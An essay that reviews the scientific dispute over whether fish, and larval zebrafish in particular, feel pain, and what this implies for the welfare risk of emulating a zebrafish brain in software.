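# Larval zebrafish, fish pain and the welfare risk of the first vertebrate brain emulation

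## Why a fish a few days old raises a question about suffering in software

The zebrafish (*Danio rerio*) is a small striped freshwater fish of the minnow family that laboratories around the world breed for research. Whole brain emulation is the attempt to scan a particular brain in fine detail and run a working copy of it as software. The first vertebrate to have its whole brain emulated will probably be a zebrafish about a week old, because neuroscientists can record and map its brain at this larval stage more completely than that of any other animal with a backbone. Biologists disagree about whether fish feel pain when injured. If they do, an accurate enough copy of a fish's brain might feel pain too, and anyone who had the file could run that copy as often as they liked.

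### A vertebrate brain small enough to copy

At 5 days post-fertilisation (dpf), a zebrafish's brain, excluding the spinal cord, measures about 0.4 by 0.8 by 0.25 millimetres. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it contains about 100,000 neurons. Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology gives 100,000 to 200,000 for the whole central nervous system, which includes the spinal cord, so the two estimates need not conflict. An adult zebrafish has around 10 million neurons, a hundred times as many, which puts emulating its brain out of reach for now.

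The larva is also transparent. Biologists breed fish whose neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when the cell is active, then follow the glow through the intact animal with a microscope. They have used this method, called calcium imaging, to record roughly 80% of the neurons in a larval brain at about one picture per second. Until about 15 days after fertilisation the fish breathes through its skin, so it can stay awake and unparalysed in a block of gel during recording. Pigment blocks the view in ordinary fish after a week or two, but pigmentless mutants stay clear for longer. Calcium imaging is about 100 times slower than the larva's fastest neurons.

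Researchers map the brain after recording its activity, once the fish is dead. They fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph each one under an electron microscope and trace the neurons and synapses from section to section. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers would like the recording and the map to come from the same animal, called the source fish, because the map shows the wiring and the recording shows how the wired cells behave. Laboratories have imaged several whole larval brains in enough detail to see synapses, and as of September 2025 they were still correcting the tracing.

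Nothing comparable exists for a mammal. The largest recordings from a mouse cover about a million neurons, or 1% of its brain, and the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of cortex. Work on insects is further along than work on fish, since researchers have already finished connectomes of adult fruit flies. The data are therefore arriving in the order worm, fly, larval fish and, considerably later, mouse.

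### Emulation and simulation

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom drew the distinction the field still uses. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce them, at some chosen level of description.

They put this more strictly in a footnote. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its input and O its output. The state changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the output depends on the state by a rule g, so that O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with its own rules F and G simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A program could reproduce every flick of a larva's tail and still be only a simulation,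 if its states changed by a different rule.

No model could meet the strict version for long, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial errors grow until the copy diverges from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that nobody could tell the model's course from one the original might have taken.

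Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues also count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. A model that meets their minimum requirements for an emulation may still be inaccurate, because they measure its fidelity to the animal separately.

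The hard part of judging whether an emulation could suffer is choosing the level of description. Sandberg and Bostrom define an emulation as a model that has all the *relevant* properties of the original, and they call the choice of those properties a crucial issue. The choice is easy for a computer, because the bits matter and the voltages behind them mostly do not. Nobody knows how much detail a model of a fish needs. Neurons and synapses might be enough, or the model might also need the hormones and slow chemical signals that spread through the tissue. The properties that produce swimming may also differ from those that produce pain, if the fish feels any.

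Sandberg and Bostrom use a separate term, "mind emulation", for a brain emulator detailed and correct enough to produce "the phenomenological effects of a mind", that is, experience. Their workshop set aside theory of mind and ethics, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their survey. The engineering literature therefore defines what would count as a copy of a fish's brain but leaves open whether the copy would feel anything.

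### Nociception, pain and sentience

A person who touches a hot pan pulls their hand away before it hurts. Nerve endings in the skin send a signal to the spinal cord, where cells pass it on to the motor neurons that move the arm. The person feels the burn slightly later, when the signal reaches the brain. The detection and the reflex are part of nociception, the process by which the nervous system registers damaging or potentially damaging stimuli, whereas pain is the feeling of hurt.

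Nociception and pain can each occur without the other. *Nociception versus Pain*, a teaching page from the University of California, San Francisco, gives an example of each. When a surgeon cuts a patient under general anaesthesia, the patient's heart rate and blood pressure may rise, which is nociception without pain. After a stroke, some patients have pain that no injury or nociceptive signal is causing.

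In 2020 the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) revised its definition of pain to "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling one that is. The 1979 version had ended with "or described in terms of such damage", which seemed to require that a sufferer be able to speak. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, explain that they wanted wording that would fit animals as well as people. They add in the notes that pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons, so finding nociceptors in a fish is not enough to show that it feels pain. They also say that an inability to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or any other animal.

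The task force's 2019 draft was worded slightly differently. It described pain as an "aversive" experience "typically caused by" injury, partly because "aversive" seemed easier to apply to animals. *Pain management in zebrafish* (Sneddon, Schroeder and colleagues, 2023) quotes that draft as if IASP had adopted it. The difference doesn't affect the dispute over fish, because both the draft and the adopted definition treat pain as an experience, for which a reflex alone is not enough.

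Both sides of the dispute over fish pain distinguish nociception from pain. The biologist Lynne Sneddon argues that fish feel pain, and her criteria require evidence of more than a reflex. The neuroscientist Brian Key argues that they do not, and says that some claims about fish feelings come from confusing nociception with pain (Key 2015). They disagree about what evidence would show that an animal has pain and not only nociception.

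Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, so it covers more than pain. An animal that feels pain is sentient, but an animal that felt no pain might still suffer in other ways, such as from fear. A creature that saw colours but never felt good or bad would have experiences without being sentient. Pain gets the most attention because biologists have tested for it more than for other forms of suffering.

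### The parts of the brain at issue

Arguments about fish pain often focus on a few structures, the rearmost of which is the spinal cord. It receives signals from the trunk and can organise a withdrawal by itself. *Deciphering animal pain*, a paper on what animal research can reveal about painful experience, says the vertebrate spinal cord also has a basic capacity for conditioning, which means learning by association or from consequences. Simple learning after an injury is therefore weaker evidence of feeling than it first appears.

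The brainstem connects the spinal cord to the rest of the brain. Its rear part, the hindbrain, handles reflexes for the head much as the cord does for the body. The optic tectum, further forward on the roof of the midbrain, is a layered structure that maps what the animal sees, combines this with other senses and steers movement towards or away from things. It is large in fish and works early in life. People who think experience could arise without a cortex often point to the tectum, while others think it is a sophisticated guidance system that works without any experience.

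The habenula is a pair of small cell clusters between the midbrain and the front of the brain. It passes signals from the forebrain to the cells that release dopamine and serotonin, and in mammals it becomes active when things turn out worse than expected. It matters here because it bears on the unpleasantness of pain, and an animal could locate an injury precisely without minding it.

The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain, at the front of the brain. In mammals, much of it develops into the cortex, a layered sheet, and scans of people in pain show activity in several cortical regions. Fish have a pallium but no layered cortex, which sceptics of fish pain consider close to decisive. Sneddon, in *Pain in aquatic animals*, replies that the bird pallium is arranged in clusters instead of layers, yet has comparable connections to the mammalian one and performs similar functions. A pallium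 therefore does not need layers to perform these functions, but this does not establish that the fish pallium performs them. A larva's pallium is also much less mature than an adult's.

### The first month

A zebrafish egg becomes a moving, transparent embryo within a day and hatches about three days after fertilisation, or three to four according to EARA, a European association that supports animal research. Recognisable movements such as scooting and fast escapes begin around hatching. The hatchling still lives on its yolk.

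Larvae start to swim freely when the swim bladder, the gas-filled organ that keeps the fish afloat, inflates at 4 to 6 days post-fertilisation (dpf). The mouth and gut work at 5 to 6 dpf, according to the review *Advantages of the zebrafish tumor xenograft model*, and the yolk is gone by 7 dpf. Laboratories usually offer the first food at 5 or 6 dpf. They could wait longer, since *Delay of Initial Feeding of Zebrafish Larvae Until 8 Days Postfertilization* reports that larvae fed late survived and grew as well as the others. Independent feeding therefore marks when a larva becomes able to take food from outside, some days before it must eat to survive.

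In practice, European law on animal experiments begins to protect zebrafish at about 5 days post-fertilization (dpf). Neuroscientists do most of their whole-brain work on larvae of 5 to 7 dpf, and one of the first whole brains imaged at synaptic resolution came from a fish at 5 dpf. The animals most likely to be emulated are therefore at or just past the legal threshold.

Zebrafish begin to shoal at 9 or 10 dpf. They pass from the larval to the juvenile stage at about a month. *Zebrafish as a Model of Cardiac Pathology and Toxicity* puts the change at around 28 dpf, while Zanichelli and colleagues put it at 30. Sexual maturity follows in the third month. However, Sneddon, Schroeder and colleagues call any fish older than 5 dpf a juvenile, so a claim about "juvenile zebrafish" may concern a fish six days or six weeks old.

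### The question

Welfare risk means the chance that one run of a model contains suffering, weighted by how bad that suffering would be. It doesn't account for the number of runs, although ten thousand runs of a low-risk model could matter more than one run of a higher-risk one.

If emulation follows the order in which the data are arriving, does welfare risk per run increase more with the step to the larval zebrafish than with the earlier step to an insect or the later step to a mammal?

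Brain size alone gives little reason to think that emulating a larval zebrafish is much more likely to produce suffering than emulating a fruit fly. An adult fly's brain has roughly 140,000 neurons, about as many as the larva's, whereas a mouse's has on the order of 100 million. If the risk is much higher for the fish, the reason must be how its nervous system is organised. It has a spinal cord, a tectum, a habenula and a pallium that correspond to parts of a mammal's nervous system, and a fly has none of these.

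The answer depends on whether fish feel pain, whether a larva about a week old does if adult fish do, and whether a model of its brain would if the larva does. Someone who gave each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance that a faithful model of the larva can feel pain at one in eight. If software cannot feel anything, the risk is zero for models of the fly, the fish and the mouse, so it does not jump from one to the next. If software can feel, the size of any jump depends mostly on the animals.

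## The case that fish feel pain

Biologists who hold that fish feel pain argue by comparison with mammals. An injured fish behaves in ways that most people would see as signs of pain in a dog or a rat, the behaviour looks too varied to be a reflex, and painkillers reduce it. Most of the evidence comes from fish well past the larval stage, above all rainbow trout. Lynne Sneddon began the trout experiments in the early 2000s with Michael Gentle, at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, and Victoria Braithwaite, at the University of Edinburgh. The most prominent other supporters of this view are Donald Broom, emeritus professor of animal welfare at Cambridge, and Culum Brown, who studies fish behaviour at Macquarie University in Sydney.

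Brown (2016), in *Fish pain*, gives an evolutionary reason to expect pain in fish. Avoiding harm matters so much to survival that the system responsible is probably ancient, and vertebrates probably share it even if different groups use different parts of the brain for it. He compares this to learning, which relies heavily on the cortex in humans, though fish learn without one. Sneddon, Wolfenden and colleagues (2018), in *Ample evidence for fish sentience and pain*, add that an animal would not keep avoiding places where it was hurt unless pain was unpleasant.

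That last step is weak, since even the spinal cord can learn to some extent from noxious stimuli. Everyone in the dispute accepts that nociception is ancient, so the experiments have to show that fish have more than nociception.

### What would count as evidence

Sneddon (2011), in *Pain Perception in Fish*, proposed three standards for pain in fish. The fish's nervous system must detect and process damage, and the fish must respond adversely to the damage and consciously experience the pain. Nobody has a direct test for conscious experience. In 2014, *Defining and assessing animal pain*, by Sneddon, Robert Elwood, Shelley Adamo and Matthew Leach, proposed observable criteria instead.

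Under the 2014 criteria, an animal's nociceptors must send signals to parts of the brain that govern motivated behaviour. The animal must also do more than pull away. It might guard the wound, stop eating or breathe faster, and painkillers should reduce these changes. Finally, the injury must alter the animal's motivation. The animal might learn to avoid the place where it was hurt, neglect things that normally hold its attention, give up food to escape the stimulus, or accept some disadvantage to get a painkiller. The four biologists look for several of these signs together rather than relying on any one.

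Much of the case that fish feel pain depends on what "reflex" means. Elwood, in *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, defines it as a short-term reaction that isn't affected by the animal's other needs. By this definition, a fish's reaction to a shock is a reflex only if it is the same whether the fish is starving or full.

In *A critique of the paper*, his response to the first trout experiments, the University of Wyoming zoologist James Rose rejects this way of drawing the line. He points out that people with extensive damage to the cerebral hemispheres still grimace, cry out and struggle when hurt, although he considers them unconscious. If he is right, complicated behaviour is not evidence of feeling.

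Some who argue that fish feel pain are also uneasy with the distinction between nociception and pain. According to Brown, he, Broom, Sneddon and Leach have all called it old-fashioned, because both belong to one system for avoiding harm. That view is hard to reconcile with the 2014 criteria, which are useful only if nociception and pain can occur separately.

### Acid and venom in the lips of trout

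In *Do fishes have nociceptors*, Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle (2003) anaesthetised rainbow trout and recorded from the nerve that serves the face while they pressed and heated the skin and applied dilute acid to it. Of the 58 receptors they found, 22 responded to both damaging pressure and heat above 40 °C, and 18 of those also responded to acid. By the usual standards for mammals, the 22 are nociceptors.

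Most of the nociceptors found in trout, the nerve cells that detect injury, had A-delta fibres, which are thin, have a fatty sheath and carry signals quickly. Mammals have more C fibres, which lack the sheath, conduct slowly and produce the lasting burn after an injury. Rose (2014) argues that the trout's A-delta fibres signal less serious injuries and trigger escape. Sneddon and colleagues reply that A-delta fibres in fish respond to the same range of stimuli as mammalian C fibres, only faster. The fibre count is therefore poor evidence for either side, because the same type of fibre may have different functions in fish and mammals.

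The signals also reach the brain. *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* reports that Dunlop and Laming recorded responses to a brush and to a pin in the spinal cord, cerebellum, tectum and telencephalon (the forebrain region that includes the pallium) of trout and goldfish. This partly meets the demand for central processing, because it shows that injury signals reach the forebrain but not what the forebrain does with them.

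In the behavioural half of their 2003 work, Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle injected bee venom, dilute acetic acid or salt water into the lips of anaesthetised trout. They handled other trout the same way without injecting them. After the fish woke, those given venom or acid breathed faster and rocked from side to side on their pectoral fins. They took almost three hours to feed again, compared with about 80 minutes for the others. The acid-injected fish also rubbed their lips on the gravel and the tank walls.

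Sneddon (2003), in *The Evidence for Pain in Fish*, then tested whether morphine would eliminate these effects. She trained 25 trout to come to a feeding ring when a light went on, and divided them into five groups of five. One group received 0.1% acetic acid in the lips, about a fiftieth the strength of vinegar. A second received acid and then morphine. The other three received salt water, morphine alone, or only handling. She watched them in 15-minute sessions, starting half an hour after the anaesthetic.

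The trout given only acid rocked 0.53 times a minute and rubbed their lips 0.80 times a minute. With morphine, those rates fell to 0.02 and 0.09. Fish that received no acid did neither. Gill beats rose from about 52 to 93 a minute in the acid-only group, but only to about 67 in every other group, including the one given acid with morphine. The acid-only fish fed again after roughly 170 minutes and the rest after about 80. Acid did not change how much the trout swam or how long they spent under cover.

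Trout could breathe faster by reflex, without feeling pain. The hindbrain controls breathing, and a surgical patient's vital signs can change under anaesthesia. Rubbing looks more deliberate, but it could also be a reflex. A frog whose spinal cord has been cut off from its brain will still wipe acid from its skin with a hind leg, as people have known since the nineteenth century. The delay in feeding is the hardest to explain as a reflex, because the trout had learned to come to the light and stopped coming for a while. Even so, a sore mouth might suppress feeding without the fish minding it.

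Rose also objected that the injection in the 2003 work, scaled to body weight, equalled 100 millilitres in a human lip. The arithmetic is right, but trout injected with the same volume of salt water fed again as soon as trout that received nothing, so the acid or venom must have caused the delay in feeding. He suggested that the acid or venom might also have reached the gills and irritated them. For that to explain the faster breathing, morphine would have had to slow it by calming the gills, and Sneddon found that morphine alone left breathing no slower than in the controls.

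Rose's criticism of the rubbing evidence was stronger. Sneddon and her co-authors proposed that the fish were slow to resume feeding because they were protecting their mouths, and that they rubbed because it eased the pain, as it does in mammals. Rose considered these explanations contradictory and asked why the fish injected with venom did not rub as well. People protect a bruised elbow and also rub it, so both explanations can be true. The lack of rubbing after venom is harder to explain. Sneddon's suggestion that different kinds of pain produce different behaviour may be true, but it makes almost any pattern of behaviour compatible with pain.

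The statistics are also a reason for caution. Each group had only five fish, and the fall in rocking only just reached the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.05). Sneddon reports seven degrees of freedom for before-and-after comparisons, where groups of that size should give four. Her test statistics for feeding and breathing are also the same as those in the nociceptor paper of that year, so the two papers should not be counted as independent replications.

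### Fear, food and relief

The 2014 criteria put most weight on changes in motivation, and Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle (2003), in *Novel Object Test*, looked for such a change in trout's fear of unfamiliar things. They lowered a tower of Duplo bricks into the tank about 10 centimetres from the fish's head and watched for 15 minutes. They did this five times at hourly intervals, using a tower of a different shape and colour each time. They tested thirty trout, ten in each of three versions of the experiment. In each version, half the fish had been injected in the lips with 2% acetic acid and half with salt water.

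Trout injected with salt water spent 77% of the time more than 10 centimetres from the bricks and 2% within 5 centimetres. For trout injected with acid, the figures were 20% and 32%. The salt-water group breathed faster when the bricks appeared, but the acid group, which was already breathing fast, did not.

In another version, Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle let the fish get used to one of the towers for eight hours a day over four days. Both groups then treated it calmly, which suggests that the trout injected with salt water had kept their distance in the first version out of fear. In the last version all ten fish received morphine, and the acid-injected trout again kept away from the new object, much as the salt-water trout did.

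The injured trout lost their fear of plastic bricks. If they had been responding only by reflex, they should have rocked and rubbed but still fled. Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle concluded that the injury took up most of the fish's attention and left little for the bricks. Humans in pain similarly do worse at tasks that need concentration. Of the trout experiments, this one is the hardest to explain as pure reflex.

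Sickness could also explain why the acid-injected trout stayed near the bricks. The bricks started about 10 centimetres away, so a sick fish that didn't move would have scored as unafraid. The morphine result counts against this explanation, since the acid was still in the fish's lips. But morphine also affected the trout injected with salt water, which approached the bricks sooner than undrugged ones did, so the drug did more than cancel the injury.

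The dose was very high, at 300 milligrams per kilogram of fish. The concentration printed in Sneddon's other morphine paper of that year may be a misprint, because it works out to a dose ten times higher still. The analysis also treats five fish seeing five objects each as 25 observations. Repeated measurements of one fish are not independent, so the very small P values exaggerate the strength of the result, though the difference between 77% and 20% is still large.

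The clearest example of fish weighing one need against another comes from goldfish. In *Trade-offs between feeding and shock avoidance in goldfish* (2008), Millsopp and Laming trained the fish to feed in one part of a tank and then gave them electric shocks there. As the shocks got stronger, the fish made fewer feeding attempts and spent less time in that area. Fish that had gone longer without food came back more often and stayed longer.

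The goldfish balanced hunger against avoiding the shock, whereas a reflex in Elwood's sense would have produced the same withdrawal from the same shock however hungry the fish was. Such a trade-off is hard to make unless the brain can compare hunger with injury on some common scale, and in humans unpleasantness serves as such a scale. Sceptics say no test of this kind can show whether making the comparison feels like anything to a fish.

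Sneddon tested whether adult zebrafish would give up a preferred place to get pain relief. The fish could choose between a furnished chamber and a bare one. They preferred the furnished one, and still did after an injection of acid or salt water. When Sneddon dissolved a painkiller in the water of the bare chamber, the acid-injected fish spent more time there, but the fish injected with salt water still preferred the furnished chamber.

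A reflex does not explain this result well, because neither the bare chamber nor the acid by itself would draw the fish in. The salt-water group also rules out the possibility that the drug was simply pleasant for any fish. The remaining explanation is that the fish learned where the effects of the acid lessened and went there, as an injured rat will choose drinking water that contains a painkiller. This comes closer than anything else in the fish literature to showing that the fish minded its injury. However, the result is known mainly from Sneddon's short accounts in review articles, so it deserves less weight than the design would otherwise justify.

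### What the painkillers prove

Sneddon told Understanding Animal Research, a British organisation that explains animal experiments to the public, that painkillers would have no effect on fish if they did not experience pain.

Morphine's effect on fish reflexes does not establish that fish feel pain. Kamunde, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *The Dose–response Relation for the Antinociceptive Effect of Morphine in a Fish*, applied electric shocks to the faces of trout, gave them one of six doses of morphine and watched for a twitch of the fins or tail, which is among the simplest reflexes a fish has. Morphine acts on nociceptive pathways from the nerve endings to the brain, so a drug that reduces the twitching may have blocked the signal before it could become a feeling.

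Correia, Cunha and colleagues (2011), in *A Novel Behavioral Fish Model of Nociception for Testing Analgesics*, provide the most careful drug data from adult zebrafish. They injected acid into the lips of male fish and used electrodes in the water to count tail flips. Activity fell after 5% acid, fell further after 10%, and stayed low for at least an hour. Morphine at 3 or 6 milligrams per kilogram, a fiftieth or less of the dose used in trout, reversed much of the decline. Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, cancelled morphine's effect.

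The naloxone result shows that morphine worked through the fish's opioid receptors and not through general sedation or stimulation, which removes a doubt that applies to the trout work. Correia and colleagues call what they study nociception throughout. Their test cannot distinguish a fish that feels pain from one whose nervous system has reduced its activity without pain.

A 2009 test on goldfish came closer to separating them. Janicke Nordgreen, Joseph Garner and colleagues fitted small heaters to the fish, gave some morphine and the rest salt water, and raised the temperature until each fish tried to escape. Morphine did not change the temperature at which they reacted, but back in their home tanks, the fish given salt water behaved more warily than those given morphine.

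Morphine reduced the goldfish's later wariness but not their escape reaction, which is what one would expect if the escape reaction is a reflex and the wariness reflects how bad the experience was. Harper's called the wariness "cognitive pain", which goes beyond what the experimenters could observe. Morphine might also make a goldfish less wary for reasons unrelated to the heat.

### Failed repeats, anglers and surgery

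In the best-known attempt to repeat the trout result, Newby and Stevens (2008) injected acetic acid into the lips of trout and saw neither the rocking and rubbing nor the delay in feeding. Sneddon attributed this to differences in method. She had anaesthetised her fish before the injection, while Newby and Stevens had not, and she suggested that the stress of being handled while conscious might have masked the response.

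Independent evidence shows that stress can mask a fish's reaction to a noxious stimulus. In *Stress-Induced Antinociception in Fish Reversed by Naloxone*, fish reacted less to such a stimulus after three or five minutes of restraint. The opioid blocker naloxone reversed the effect of three minutes, which suggests that the fish's own opioid system caused it. Naloxone did not reverse the effect of five minutes, which may depend on other systems. Trout also react less after a dominant fish has bullied them for a week. Similarly, soldiers and athletes report noticing an injury only after the battle or match.

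Sneddon's reply is plausible, but if a strong reaction shows pain and a missing reaction shows pain that stress has suppressed, the acid test can no longer count against fish pain. A larger experiment that anaesthetised some trout and not others, with the same acid, tanks and observers, would settle the matter. Stevens also co-wrote the later zebrafish and trout morphine studies, in which the fish did react to the noxious stimulus. Both times, he and his colleagues called the reaction nociception.

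The effects also vary between species. Acid made zebrafish swim less but did not change the trout's swimming. The zebrafish in Correia's experiment received a hundred times the concentration that Sneddon first used in trout, and about six times the volume for their weight. Some of their inactivity may therefore have been sickness rather than pain, although morphine would not be expected to cure an acid burn.

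Rose notes that many anglers have caught the same fish repeatedly within minutes, and that trout willingly eat crayfish and spiny fish. He asks how many people would be ready to eat within three hours of a lemon-sized injection of acid or venom in the lip.

Sneddon cites contrary field data. Beukema found in 1970 that carp became harder to catch after being hooked once and that pike learned to avoid hooks, and Kieffer and colleagues reported in 1995 that smallmouth bass did not return to their nests after anglers released them. Neither set of observations is strong evidence about whether fish feel pain. A hungry trout may accept a second hook for the same reason that Millsopp and Laming's hungry goldfish accepted more shocks. Carp that avoid hooks have learned to do so, but learning does not require pain. Still, brief indifference to a hook suggests that any pain trout feel from it is less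 overwhelming than a human's would be.

Injury changes how zebrafish behave. Sneddon, Schroeder and colleagues review experiments in which adults swam less, in simpler paths and closer to the bottom after an experimenter clipped their tail fins. Adding lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, to the water prevented these changes. Zebrafish with implanted tags also swam in a less complex way than undisturbed fish, although sceptics note that fish often resume swimming and feeding soon after tags are surgically implanted. In other species, opioids given around surgery have reduced the changes in behaviour but have had no clear effect on heart rate, breathing or blood chemistry. The lidocaine result does not distinguish pain from nociception, because a local anaesthetic blocks the nerve itself.

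### How widely scientists accept fish pain

In 2016 the journal *Animal Sentience* published Brian Key's argument that fish cannot feel pain because they lack a cortex, together with replies. Brown counted 34 commentaries, of which three supported Key, and concluded that there was a broad consensus that fish most likely feel pain. The count is informative but overstates support for his side. Scientists choose whether to comment, and, as Brown acknowledges in discussing agnostic commentators, someone can reject Key's argument without believing that fish feel pain.

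Two years later, Sneddon, Broom, Brown and five others published a target article in the same journal that called the scepticism "sentience denial" and accused particular critics of misrepresenting the experiments. Two of those critics, Ben Diggles and Howard Browman, replied that they were practising organised scepticism and accused their opponents of blind faith. In their response to the commentaries, Sneddon and colleagues pointed out that surgeons once withheld pain relief from babies because they believed babies could not feel pain. They proposed that if an animal looks as if it is in pain, we should assume that it is until someone shows otherwise. This rule puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, but it is not evidence that fish feel pain.

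Shelley Adamo, a commentator who had helped write the 2014 criteria, pointed out that a programmed machine could produce the responses the criteria list. Sneddon and colleagues answered that a computer only mimics what its programmers know to be the right response, whereas a fish has an evolved nervous system with internal states of its own. This answer works for a chatbot or a simple robot, but less well for an emulation of a fish, because the emulation would get its responses from copying the nervous system, not from programmers.

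The strongest institutional statement came in December 2023 from a working group of FELASA, the Federation of European Laboratory Animal Science Associations. In its report, Sneddon, Schroeder and colleagues say the evidence shows that fishes meet the criteria for experiencing pain "beyond a reasonable doubt". They recommend painkillers for zebrafish after tagging and major surgery. They also tell staff to watch for long periods of immobility and for fish that stay near the bottom of the tank, but say no single sign on their list is enough to establish pain.

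The report carries weight as guidance for laboratories, but Sneddon is its first author, so it is not an independent assessment of her experiments. It also argues, circularly, that zebrafish must experience pain because researchers now use them to study it. A fish with only nociception could still be useful for testing drugs.

Reviewers outside Sneddon's circle lean the same way but are more guarded. In *Current Methods to Investigate Nociception and Pain in Zebrafish*, Ohnesorge, Heinl and Lewejohann (2021), who work mostly at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, see mounting evidence that fish can perceive pain and agree that no single indicator is sufficient. They also recommend comparing a painful stimulus with one that is frightening or unpleasant but causes no injury, to avoid mistaking alarm for pain. Salt water controls do not provide this comparison.

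Rocha, Félix and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Zebrafish (Danio rerio) Welfare Using Immersion Analgesics*, state flatly that fish feel pain. They searched five databases for studies of painkillers dissolved in the water. Only six of 4,231 records met their criteria, and all six were on larvae. They also say the field still has no established indicators of pain in fish. *Fish welfare in a changing world*, another recent review, goes furthest. It attributes to fish emotional states that guide memory and planning and that depend on structures corresponding to the mammalian cortex.

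Some researchers have moved on from asking whether fish feel pain to estimating how much they feel. In 2025 Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Wladimir Alonso and colleagues estimated that a rainbow trout left to suffocate in air at a slaughterhouse feels about ten minutes of moderate to intense pain, with a range of roughly two to 22 minutes. They based the estimate on how long trout take to lose consciousness and on judgements of how bad each stage is likely to be. Because the estimate assumes that trout feel pain, it can help a regulator compare methods of slaughter but is not evidence for that assumption.

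The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness is more cautious and has drawn wider support. A group of scientists and philosophers launched it at New York University in April 2024, and it has since gathered hundreds of signatures. The signatories find "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in mammals and birds. For all other vertebrates, including fish, and for insects, they make the weaker claim that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of it. They add that it would be irresponsible to ignore this possibility in decisions that affect the animal. The declaration is about consciousness in general, not pain specifically.

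## The case that fish do not feel pain

The main argument against fish pain starts from brain anatomy. Brian Key, who heads a laboratory on brain growth and regeneration at the University of Queensland, made it in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* (2015) and again in *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016), the version that drew the most replies.

Key begins with humans because only they can report pain. He argues that human pain depends on the cerebral cortex, which can produce pain because it has distinct areas, maps of the body, layers, columns of cells, and dense connections within and between areas. Key holds that the structure of neural tissue determines what it can do, so a vertebrate without these features, or something that works the same way, cannot feel pain. He concludes that fish have neither and so do not feel pain.

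The conclusion follows if every step is true. The argument depends most on the step from humans to all vertebrates, because it turns a fact about how one species feels pain into a requirement for every other. Key treats the features as necessary but not sufficient, so an animal that had them might still feel no pain. He also concedes that experimenters have studied only a few of the roughly 30,000 species of fish.

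### Behaviour without feeling

Key first argues that the behaviour of injured fish is weak evidence that they feel pain. People with a completely severed spinal cord still pull a leg away from a noxious stimulus to the foot, though they feel nothing there. Zebrafish embryos start to flick their tails in response to touch about 21 hours after fertilisation, before the front of the forebrain has taken on a distinct shape. Slightly older embryos still respond to touch with a burst of swimming after their spinal cord has been cut off from the brain.

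Key's best example is an experiment in which Matthies and Franklin disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem in rats, then injected formalin, an irritant, into their paws. The rats still shook and licked the paw and kept it off the floor. Morphine reduced this behaviour in rats with an intact forebrain but had no effect in rats with a disconnected one. Key concludes that the feeling of pain arises in the forebrain and that morphine relieves it by acting there.

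The experiment counts against treating a trout's lip-rubbing as proof of pain, since a rat's brainstem can produce equally well-directed behaviour without the forebrain. The morphine result fits Key's argument less well, because morphine nearly abolished rubbing in Sneddon's trout, and if trout resemble rats, it did so by acting on the forebrain. Key points out that nobody knows where morphine acts in a fish. An experimenter could find out by injecting a small dose directly into the pallium.

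Since the 1960s biologists have also removed the front of the forebrain, including the pallium, from goldfish and tilapia. The fish still flee a net as nimbly and escape an electric shock as quickly as before. In the usual learning test, a light warns the fish that a shock is coming in one half of a tank, and the fish must learn to swim to the other half. After the surgery fish learn this more slowly, but many still learn it. Key infers that the escape is a reflex of the lower brain and spinal cord, and that learning only links the light to that reflex.

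These operations show that a fish can escape without its forebrain, but not that it feels nothing without one, because its pain might arise further back in the brain. Key also interprets similar results differently in rats and fish. Rats without a working forebrain fail to learn to avoid shocks, and he counts this as evidence that rats feel pain. When fish partly lose the same ability, he remains convinced that they learn by reflex. Gagliano, an ecologist, objected that Key applies human criteria to rodents but not to fish. It would be more informative to remove the forebrain from goldfish and repeat the test in which they weighed hunger against shock. If the fish stopped adjusting their behaviour to their hunger, the forebrain would be doing more than linking a light to a reflex.

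Key also argues that a fish in pain would protect an injured fin. Yet fish with amputated tail fins can swim steadily against a current, and fish with fin rot, a disease that eats the fin away, feed and swim as usual. However, a fish in a current must swim or be swept away, so its swimming is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a choice, and the zebrafish with clipped tails did swim less.

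### Hooks, implants and sharks

James Rose, who has argued since 2002 that pain needs a cortex, thinks Key conceded too much by concentrating on the brain. In *Pain in fish* (2016), Rose asks why, if fish can feel pain, they don't act as if they are in pain. He cites the many fish that behave almost normally after surgeons implant radio transmitters in them, along with the angling records he had used against Sneddon.

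His newer evidence comes from sharks and rays, which according to Rose have no nociceptors at all. They still swim away when an angler hooks them, and some leap. If he is right, an animal can flee or leap on a line without even detecting an injury. Rose adds that sharks have survived perfectly well without pain, which answers Brown's argument that avoiding harm matters too much for any vertebrate to lack pain. This does not show that trout feel nothing, since trout do have nociceptors.

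Key calls fish's responses reflexes. Rose considers that too narrow, because people do many complicated things unconsciously that are not reflexes. He also rejects Key's suggestion that the disruption of normal behaviour could be a sign of pain, which leaves hardly any behaviour that could change his mind. People who think fish feel pain also make their view harder to disprove when they attribute a missing reaction to stress.

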